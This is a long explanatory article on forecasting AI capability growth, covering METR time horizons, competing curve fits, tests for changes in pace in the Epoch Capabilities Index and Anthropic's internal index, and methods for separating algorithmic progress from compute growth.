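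The two-part model needs a separate test because it predicted no slowdown until the summer of 2026. If o3's 92-minute horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 6.5 hours by early July. In the model, reasoning had just passed its inflection point by then and was at about half its final value. That left room for roughly one more doubling, to 13 hours, or about 20 hours on the revised tasks, plus somewhat more from any remaining growth in base capability. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is about twice the higher figure. This counts against the model, but less decisively, because METR measured Astra on a newer set of tasks and the model's ceiling is a rough calculation.

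Neither failure rules out the broader idea of overlapping S-curves. Its supporters can say that a third breakthrough arrived in 2026, and with enough breakthroughs, a series of S-curves can fit any rising trend. To forecast with it, they would have to say in advance which technique is driving growth and when its gains will run out.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The opposite claim, that horizons were about to explode, turned on the same mismatch of scales. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, an analyst fitted METR's data with a hyperbola:

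H = C/(t_s − t)^q

Here H is the horizon and t is the date. As t approaches t_s, the bracket shrinks to zero and the horizon goes to infinity. A larger q makes t_s later. It was November 2025 with q = 1, May 2026 with q = 2, and November 2026 with q = 3. With q = 1, the hyperbola's average squared error was a third of the exponential's.

Another reader checked the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the original scale. Refitting the exponential to the horizons cut its total error from 1.29 to 0.11, about half the error of the hyperbola with q = 2 (0.21). The hyperbola also did much worse when the reader fitted it to the logarithms. The analyst accepted the correction and amended the post.

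The original results already contained a hint that something was wrong, because the hyperbola's fit kept improving as q increased to 40. If t_s is set to q/k, the hyperbola is proportional to

(1 − kt/q)^(−q)

As q grows, this expression approaches eᵏᵗ, an exponential with growth rate k. The best-fitting hyperbolas were therefore the ones closest to an exponential.

The November 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 dates have all passed, and horizons are still at about a working week, which rules out the three most dramatic versions. A hyperbola with a large q remains possible, but its forecasts would almost match an exponential's for several years. The theoretical arguments for expecting faster-than-exponential growth are separate from these fits.

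Both analyses fitted only the exponential in logarithms, then penalized it for missing the newest and largest horizons. This unequal treatment produced apparent evidence for a plateau in one case and for an imminent explosion in the other. A fair comparison requires choosing one measure of error before fitting any curve, preferably one that suits the kind of errors in the measurements.

### The same progress on different scales

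Even a fair comparison can show only whether a particular measure grows exponentially. METR's formula for a model's chance of success represents ability as log h, the logarithm of the horizon. If METR had reported log h as its headline number, the same data would have shown a linear rise instead of an exponential one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is close to being that alternative. It rises about five points each time the horizon doubles, so a 15-point gain and an eightfold increase in the horizon represent the same improvement.

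Taking hours literally as units of capability has odd consequences. The horizon rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6. In hours, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

The essay that questioned the index's intervals suggests that the logarithm of the horizon might be closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task becomes harder for them. A child may need minutes to work out a multiplication that an adult recalls at once, but few people would say the adult is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human task times behave this way, steady gains in AI ability would appear as exponential growth in the horizon. The essay concludes more broadly that benchmarks can rank models, and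 perhaps show roughly which gaps are larger, but can't establish equal units of capability.

Relabelling the vertical axis doesn't change the date on which a model first completes month-long tasks half the time. Two forecasters may agree on every such date without agreeing that progress is "really" exponential, or may both call it exponential and still differ by years. It still makes sense to ask whether the logarithm of METR's horizon will keep rising in a straight line, because the horizon is a defined measurement.

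Some alternative scales change the shape of the curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI's reliability at each task length with people's, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. It finds stronger support for faster-than-exponential growth on this human-relative scale than on METR's.

Under a definition of that kind, a model's horizon becomes infinite once the model is as reliable as people at every task length in the comparison, even if it is only slightly better than the previous version. METR plays down its data on human reliability because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. If many of their failures came from giving up early, the human-relative horizon would reach infinity too soon.

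Measures based on everyday work suggest the opposite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates that convert index scores into METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart implied.

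A constant 33-fold gap would be only five doublings, which the trend would soon make up. Slower growth matters more because the gap would keep widening. But employees choose which tasks to give to AI, and they may hand over harder ones as the models improve. That would slow the measured growth even if the models were improving as fast as METR's tests suggest.

### What the record excludes

The data rule out some curves. METR found that an exponential fitted its horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours. Ge and colleagues suggested that more recent growth might be linear, and the horizon rose by about 12 minutes a month between o3 and GPT-5. But at that rate it would have reached about 4 hours by April 2026, or 6 on the revised tasks, which is below even the lower end of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours.

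The record also rules out low ceilings, but only up to roughly the level already reached. An S-curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth, and the percentage gap equals the share of the ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the gap is 10%, which METR couldn't detect. At half the ceiling, it is 50%, or one full doubling, which is about the size of a typical measurement error. With horizons at about 40 hours, the record is strong evidence against a ceiling of 20 hours but provides almost no evidence about one of 400 hours.

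A slowdown could therefore become visible quite late. Going from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about a year at the current pace. An unbroken trend up to November 2026 could still be followed by an obvious slowdown by the end of 2027.

Mild acceleration is just as hard to detect in the record. We can roughly compare the straight line and the quadratic in the Bayesian reanalysis by using its dates and assuming that the two curves agreed at the end of 2025. One year later, the quadratic's horizon is twice as long as the line's, again about the size of the measurement error. It is more than five times as long after two years and more than 20 times as long after three.

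For forecasts up to about a year ahead, better measurements would help more than a better curve. Beyond two years, the choice of curve matters more than any plausible error in the data. Going from GPT-5.2's 5.9 hours in December 2025 to a 40-hour week took 2.8 doublings in 11 months or less. Over 11 months, the straight line predicts 2.6 doublings and the quadratic predicts 3.4, a difference too small for METR's measurements to detect.

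## How can a real change of pace be told from noise?

Analysts have claimed two abrupt changes in the pace of recent AI progress. Epoch AI found that general capability began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, and METR found that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025.

Each claim is based on only a few models, and searching a short series for a break will often find one that isn't real. A claimed break is more credible if later models fit the new trend, if the break also appears in another measure, if a cause known from outside the data explains it, and if it still appears when individual models are removed.

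### The 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record on the index. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, avoiding both ends of the series, and for each date fitted two straight lines that meet at the break. The best fit had its break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

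Adding a break to the trend lowers the Akaike information criterion from 48.8 to 43.6, which Epoch AI converts into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. But with 17 data points, the small-sample version of the criterion is more appropriate, and it reduces the ratio to about 2.2. The F statistic for the break is about 10, not far above the minimum of 8.68 that applies when an analyst searches for the break date.

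Epoch AI also resampled the data, drawing models at random with repeats, and refitted both curves to each of 2,000 resampled sets. The bend had the lower Akaike score in 90% of them. That figure overstates the support for the bend, because the score counts a repeated model as new evidence, which favours the more flexible curve. The resampling is more useful for showing how uncertain the bend's size and date are. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

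Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers). But the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting break and 24 days after the end of the interval.

The mismatch may arise because two connected lines can approximate a sudden jump only by steepening before it. Two unconnected lines can also be fitted to Epoch AI's published scores, one to the nine records before September 2024 and one to the eight since. They rise by 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of nearly 5 points between them, and fit slightly better than the connected lines. Part of the 2024 acceleration may therefore have been a one-off gain. Using 13.5 points a year instead of 15.5 lowers a two-year forecast by about 4 points, or almost one doubling of the time horizon.

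The evidence for the unconnected lines depends on how the analyst chose the date. Their test statistic is about 10, which exceeds the 7.6 needed with this many models if the analyst picked September 2024 in advance because of o1-preview. It is too low if the analyst found the date by searching, because the threshold is then at least 11.72.

The size of the acceleration depends even more on where the record starts:

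| Start of the record | Records before September 2024 | Points a year before | Points a year since | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 9 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 6 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 | 3.1 | 13.5 | 4.3 |

Epoch AI reports that leaving out models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Progress speeds up in every row, but the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranges from 1.6 to 4.3. GPT-4's score has a large effect on the last row. Epoch AI gives the March 2023 version 125.8 points, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and the June 2023 version 121.9. Using the June score instead raises the earlier slope from 3.1 to 6.6 points a year and lowers the ratio to about 2.

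Epoch AI also found a 40% acceleration in a second measure, METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. That date fits the arrival of reasoning models better than the date from the first measure, but the change is less than half as large. The two datasets also share many of their leading models, so a model that was unusually strong for its date would bend both trends upward.

### How soon a doubling of pace would show

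Ho and colleagues used simulations to test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration. They generated artificial benchmark scores in which capability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast. They then fitted two joined lines to the best models and counted the acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. The amount of noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

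Ho and colleagues also ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in five really contained a doubling and the method never missed one, about 60% of its alarms would still be false.

The method reacts quickly partly because it uses only the ratio of the slopes and doesn't account for uncertainty in the newer one. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof. On the real data, the ratio for 2024 was 1.95, just below the threshold of two, so the method didn't detect that acceleration.

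### Eight curves tested on later models

Epoch AI's April 2026 study, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, judged curves by their forecasts instead of their fit. Epoch AI used four measures, all on roughly linear scales: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each:

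| Curve | Formula or rule | Progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and the rest | A jump and a new constant pace |
| Bent line | One line or two joined lines, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
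| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Eventually very fast acceleration |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability on a finite date |

The list contains no S-curve, and Epoch AI constrained several of the curves so that they couldn't slow down. The study therefore tests acceleration against a constant pace and provides little evidence about a slowdown.

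Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window test. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this until no models were left. As in real forecasting, the fitted parameters never depend on the models being predicted.

The main score was the root mean square error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose the six-month period before comparing the curves, so it couldn't pick a period that favoured one of them. It also calculated errors for the next model alone and for periods of 3, 9 and 12 months.

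Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could conclude that progress had sped up, but not exactly by how much.

Epoch AI also checked whether the results depended on the choice of models by preparing each data series in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into a daily series, either flat between records or rising steadily from one to the next. The steadily rising version prevents a burst of frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

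Epoch AI then removed one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series, and checked whether the winning curve changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. With 20 or fewer models, one such trial is enough, so the rule is sensitive to results that depend on a single model. Epoch AI describes it as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

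Because successive windows overlap, several of them are used to predict the same models, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. Only three separate six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026, so one good stretch for reasoning models could largely decide the comparison.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that benchmark and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

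The three measures that did speed up aren't fully independent either. All of them lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index. Agreement among the three measures supports the view that progress sped up in these fields, but is weaker evidence that it sped up in AI capabilities generally.

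### Was the reasoning split chosen after seeing the data?

Epoch AI almost certainly had the 2024 data in mind when it included the reasoning split. Ho and colleagues had already noted that a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress, and that every model to set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's analysis of data up to December 2025 also linked the faster progress to reasoning models.

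An expanding window doesn't solve this problem, because it fits the slopes only to past scores but still lets later scores influence which curves are considered. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to include a separate line for reasoning models, and couldn't have drawn one until at least two such models existed. The split therefore couldn't have predicted the jump, and its advantage came from predicting the scores that followed.

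Even so, this split is better justified than a break found by searching the data. Each model is assigned to a line based on its training, not its score. The developers' new methods were also publicly known and could plausibly raise both the level of capability and its pace of improvement.

The split can't show which new method mattered. Epoch AI acknowledges that, within the same few months, developers began training models to write out their reasoning, relied more on reinforcement learning and used more computing power for each answer. Because these changes overlapped, their effects are hard to separate. A forecaster who expects the faster pace to continue needs to know which of them caused it, because each could stop producing gains at a different time.

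Results from new models can test the split. Now that leading models all reason, the record should keep rising along a single straight line from late 2024 onward. Another large change of pace would show that two lines aren't enough to fit the data.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

The next apparent break came with a single model. Anthropic looks for acceleration in the AECI, its in-house version of the ECI, by fitting two lines and dividing the newer slope by the older one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reference page on the method, describes the AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores link those benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable.

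For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic reported slope ratios from about 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where it put the breakpoint. A simple calculation shows how one model could produce such a range. As its title indicates, *Over eight months of progress in two* puts the new model's gain at more than eight months of earlier progress within two months, which leaves it about six months ahead of the old line. If the fitted line bends m months before the model's release and passes through its score, then

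slope ratio = (m + 6)/m = 1 + 6/m

The ratio is 1.9 if the bend comes seven months before the release and 4 if it comes two months before. The same jump can therefore produce any ratio in that range, and the ratio doesn't show whether progress will stay faster. A real change of pace and a one-off jump look the same until more models are released.

A one-off jump was plausible. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. Its training compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP by the post's guess, would be close to the industry's trend but could still have been above Anthropic's own trend. If so, progress might slow again once Anthropic's compute returned to trend. The post also warns that Anthropic may have tuned its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI relative to Epoch AI's index.

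A reader commented on the post that Claude Opus 4.7 continued the earlier linear trend, and took this as confirmation that Mythos hadn't sped up the Opus models. A filter that keeps only record-setting models would have hidden this, because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview.

If Opus 4.7 belongs to a smaller tier than Mythos Preview, it can't show whether the largest models had begun to improve faster. The same comment raised the possibility that Anthropic had distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos by training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. In that case, Mythos might have kept the Opus line from falling behind. The data available at that point supported a one-time jump more clearly than a lasting change in the rate of improvement, but couldn't rule out either.

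### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More models arrived over the following months, many of which outsiders could not see. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's less precise overall judgement was that the current pace on well-specified tasks was about twice the earlier one, though it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Thomas reports in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varies even more than the statistical interval suggests when METR changes its method. The interval would also be too narrow if the analysts chose October 2025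 because the chart bends there.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

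These internal models help to separate a one-time jump from a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single step and the pace was otherwise unchanged. thezvi thinks that explanation no longer works when the internal models are included.

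As a rough check, the slope-ratio formula shows that a single jump worth six months of progress would produce a ratio of 1 + 6/12, or 1.5, a year after October 2025. That is the bottom of METR's interval. The central estimate of 1.9 implies about 11 extra months of progress during the year, roughly five more than the Mythos jump would explain. The new points therefore favour a faster pace, though they don't completely rule out a jump alone as the explanation.

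Adding internal models can also introduce a bias. Older models may have sat unreleased for months too, so an analyst who dates them by release but dates new ones by the end of training would make recent progress look faster than it was. Counting 12 months of progress as 10 overstates the pace by 20%, enough to turn a true ratio of 1.6 into 1.9. A fair comparison dates every model the same way and includes older unreleased models as well as new ones. METR did identify one unreleased model from 2022.

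### How the baseline affects the result

A ratio of 1.9 could reflect fast recent progress, slow earlier progress or both. Infobae reports that METR warned growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace was a fifth higher than the measured baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

METR also described the baseline in more than one way. In its overall judgement, it compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year appeared to match that of the two years from October 2023.

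The extra months matter because they fall before the break that Epoch AI dated to April 2024. If Anthropic's models had followed the same two slopes as Epoch AI's record, 8.3 and then 15.5 points a year, their average pace over the two years from October 2023 would have been 13.7 points a year. A pace 1.9 times that average would be only 1.7 times the pace after April 2024. Anthropic's own slopes may have been different, but a baseline that includes slower months from before an earlier acceleration will make the next acceleration look larger than it is.

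### Compute growth and AI assistance

After Mythos Preview, outsiders could only guess whether unusually large training runs explained the gain. METR had Anthropic's compute records and was confident that growth in training compute hadn't sped up enough to explain the acceleration. Removing this obvious confound is the most important advantage its study has over a curve fitted to public scores. Training compute may still account for much of Anthropic's total progress.

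METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. Infobae reports METR's estimate of AI's share as about 80%, with great uncertainty. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, that share would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have progressed at 1.18 times the old pace without AI. If AI's share was only half, the pace without it would have been 1.45 times the old pace.

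The timing complicates this explanation. METR thought that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began, and that AI's contribution grew later. The fitted break therefore seems to come before its main proposed cause, just as the 2024 break came before reasoning models. A gradual change with several causes would fit the evidence better than a single abrupt change in October 2025.

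Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. The figure had been about half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

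AI's share of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety threshold, which concerns AI compressing two years of research progress into one. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. If, on the central estimates, AI raised the pace from 1.18 to 1.9 times the old one, it multiplied progress by about 1.6, which is below the threshold of 2. But the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain enough that the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

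METR's finding is somewhat more credible because its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, and so had less reason to see one in ambiguous data. But METR's researchers still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence after the investigation, according to Scripps News.

### Evidence outside the company

Outsiders can check only part of METR's case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

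A second measure from outside Anthropic would help, but revenue is a poor candidate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

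The combined revenue of two companies can grow faster each year even if neither company speeds up. Suppose one company has ten times the revenue of another but grows 3.5-fold a year while the other grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. A breakpoint fitted to the total would reflect the faster-growing company's rising share of revenue, not a change in either company's growth rate.

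METR's time horizons are a better comparison and show a smaller change. Under the revised task suite, horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. If the whole industry's pace had doubled, the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.2 months. In METR's November 2026 measurements, it was roughly 3.6 months, a pace about 20% faster than the earlier trend.

Those measurements don't contradict a doubling of pace at Anthropic, because they cover several developers and METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, which METR says could make the improvement look larger than it is. New models and an examination of compute support METR's case for faster progress at Anthropic, but the horizon data don't yet confirm that the pace has doubled.

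## How are gains from better algorithms separated from growth in compute?

Outsiders rarely have a company's compute records, though METR did in its study of Anthropic. They usually have to use public scores, release dates and rough compute estimates to work out how much of past progress came from larger training runs and how much from better methods and data.

### Why the frontier record shows only the sum

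Suppose a model's score depends on its training compute and its release date:

score = a · log₁₀(compute) + b · time + constant

Here a is the number of points gained from ten times as much compute with the same methods, and b is the number of points that better methods add each year at the same compute. If frontier compute grows 4.5 times a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.653 a year. If the record score rises 15 points a year, then

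0.653a + b = 15

Many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation. They all give the same line through the past data, so they fit it equally well by any measure. The table compares two such pairs, with b rounded.

| | a = 10, b = 8.5 | a = 20, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year from compute | 6.5 | 13 |
| Points a year from better methods | 8.5 | 2 |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | 7-fold | 1.25-fold |
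| Points a year if compute growth halves on the log scale | 11.7 | 8.5 |

The two explanations give the same forecast until compute growth changes. If compute growth halves on the log scale, from 4.5 times a year to about 2.1, the forecast gain falls by 3.3 points a year under one explanation and by 6.5 under the other.

Effective compute comes from rearranging the same equation:

score = a · log₁₀(compute × 10^(bt/a)) + constant

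The expression in the brackets is effective compute, with t counted in years from the reference date. Better methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(b/a) each year. Because a is in the denominator of the exponent, a modest error in a, the benefit of extra compute, becomes a large error in the rate of algorithmic progress.

Models that lie off the compute trend can distinguish between the two explanations. If two models come out in the same month and one used ten times as much compute, the time term is the same for both, so their scores differ by a, which is 10 points under one explanation and 20 under the other. Two models with the same compute released a year apart differ by b.

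Separating the two gains is easier when models of the same age differ widely in compute. The standard error of a, the estimated gain in score per tenfold increase in compute, is roughly s/(d√n), where s is the noise in the scores, n is the number of models and d is the standard deviation of log₁₀(compute) around its own time trend. With ten models and noise of 3 points, the standard error is about 5 points if compute typically lies within a factor of 1.5 of its trend, so it would be hard to tell a gain of 10 points per tenfold increase from one of 20. If compute varies by a factor of ten around the trend, the standard error is about 1 point. Keeping only frontier models helps when tracking the best models, but it discards much of the data needed to separate the two causes.

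### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as developers make it larger and give it more data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that no model could avoid, and the other letters are constants.

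They then treated better methods as equivalent to having more parameters and more data, both growing at a steady rate:

effective N = N · e^(gt) and effective D = D · e^(ht)

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If better methods raise effective N at a rate g per year and effective D at a rate h, they raise effective compute at the rate g + h. The compute needed to reach a given loss then halves every ln 2/(g + h) years.

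The data covered more than 400 language models, tested on three standard text collections between 2012 and 2023. Of these, 231 had all the necessary information. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, since models built by the same team have related errors. Compute ranged over eight orders of magnitude, a wider range than a series of frontier models covers.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared them by cross-validation, leaving out one model at a time. The version they chose has a separate A and B for each text collection but the same rate of progress for all of them. Another version had a slightly lower prediction error (0.0485 against 0.0486), but it had two more parameters and a different rate for each collection.

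The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (1.8 to 6.4). Pooling the ten best versions instead of using only one gave a median of 7.8 months but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or from 1.6-fold to more than 250-fold a year.

In some versions, better methods change the exponents, so that extra compute becomes more or less valuable over time. These versions predicted held-out models almost as well as the chosen one, so the data couldn't show whether better methods help equally at every scale.

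If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. But Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any two models in their data, and they warn that methods that help large models may do little for small ones. They also acknowledge that the contributions of compute and methods are hard to separate even in this dataset.

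### When a laboratory's methods influence its choice of compute

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can go wrong if that is false. He simplifies the scaling law to its data term:

ln L = constant − β · (ln D + ε) − β′ · t

Here ε is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the average for that date, and β′/β is the rate of algorithmic progress. The analyst can't observe ε, but laboratories can, at least roughly, because they test methods in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use.

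If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes gains from the methods to the data. It overestimates β and so underestimates algorithmic progress. It does the opposite if laboratories with weaker methods use more data to compensate, or if the leader can win without a very large training run. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible.

Whitfill simulated this bias using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate averaged 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much quality varies between laboratories, which he had to assume. Including more models would not remove the bias, because it doesn't come from chance errors.

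One comparison suggests that the 2024 estimate overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding methods fixed give a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in the historical fit. Taken at face value, this means the fit overstated the rate ninefold. Applying the same correction to the whole estimate would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

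Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. A correction that large also conflicts with direct comparisons between models. In Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with other GPT models gives a 2- to 5-fold efficiency gain each year. A six-year halving time would allow less than a twofold gain over the whole period between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

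### Models trained by the same recipe

Gains from better algorithms are easier to separate from growth in compute when one developer trains several sizes of model with the same data and methods, because differences in compute then explain most of the differences in capability. Ho and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to split the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index into a compute term and a methods term, C = k log F + b, where k log F is the compute term and b is the methods term.

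They estimated k from 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama models. The average was 0.168. With that value fixed, they calculated b for every model and found that, among frontier models, it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so this estimate attributes slightly more than half of progress to better methods. The remaining 0.25 units are what k implies if compute grows 4.5 times a year. A different k divides the same total differently, just as in the worked example:

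| How k was estimated | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7–50) |
| All models together, ignoring dates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold (1.1–6.5) |
| Regression on compute and date | 0.12 | 0.37 | 20-fold (7–40) |

The k in the last row is the value that the other two figures imply. The choice of Llama family alone changes the answer fivefold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 differed from the other two families, and they distrusted its estimate but had no strong reason to leave it out.

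The fourth row has a known bias because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line through all the models attributes some of the gain from methods to compute. The regression in the last row includes both variables, but their effects are hard to separate because they rose together. Using families with a shared recipe is the best-justified method in the table, though 12 models are too few for a precise answer.

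### Testing the innovations directly

Experiments can also separate the causes, because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known improvements. They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one.

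Most of the changes gave less than a twofold gain. They included new activation functions, better ways to encode word order, and different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older type of network, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Their effects partly overlapped, so multiplying published gains would overstate progress.

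These small-scale gains came nowhere near 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then varied the compute to see whether the gains grew with scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the earlier type of network that it largely replaced after 2017. In both cases the loss above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of compute, but with different exponents:

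LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × compute^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × compute^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute each network needs for the same result. The ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute grows in proportion to

(Transformer compute)^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ (Transformer compute)^0.39

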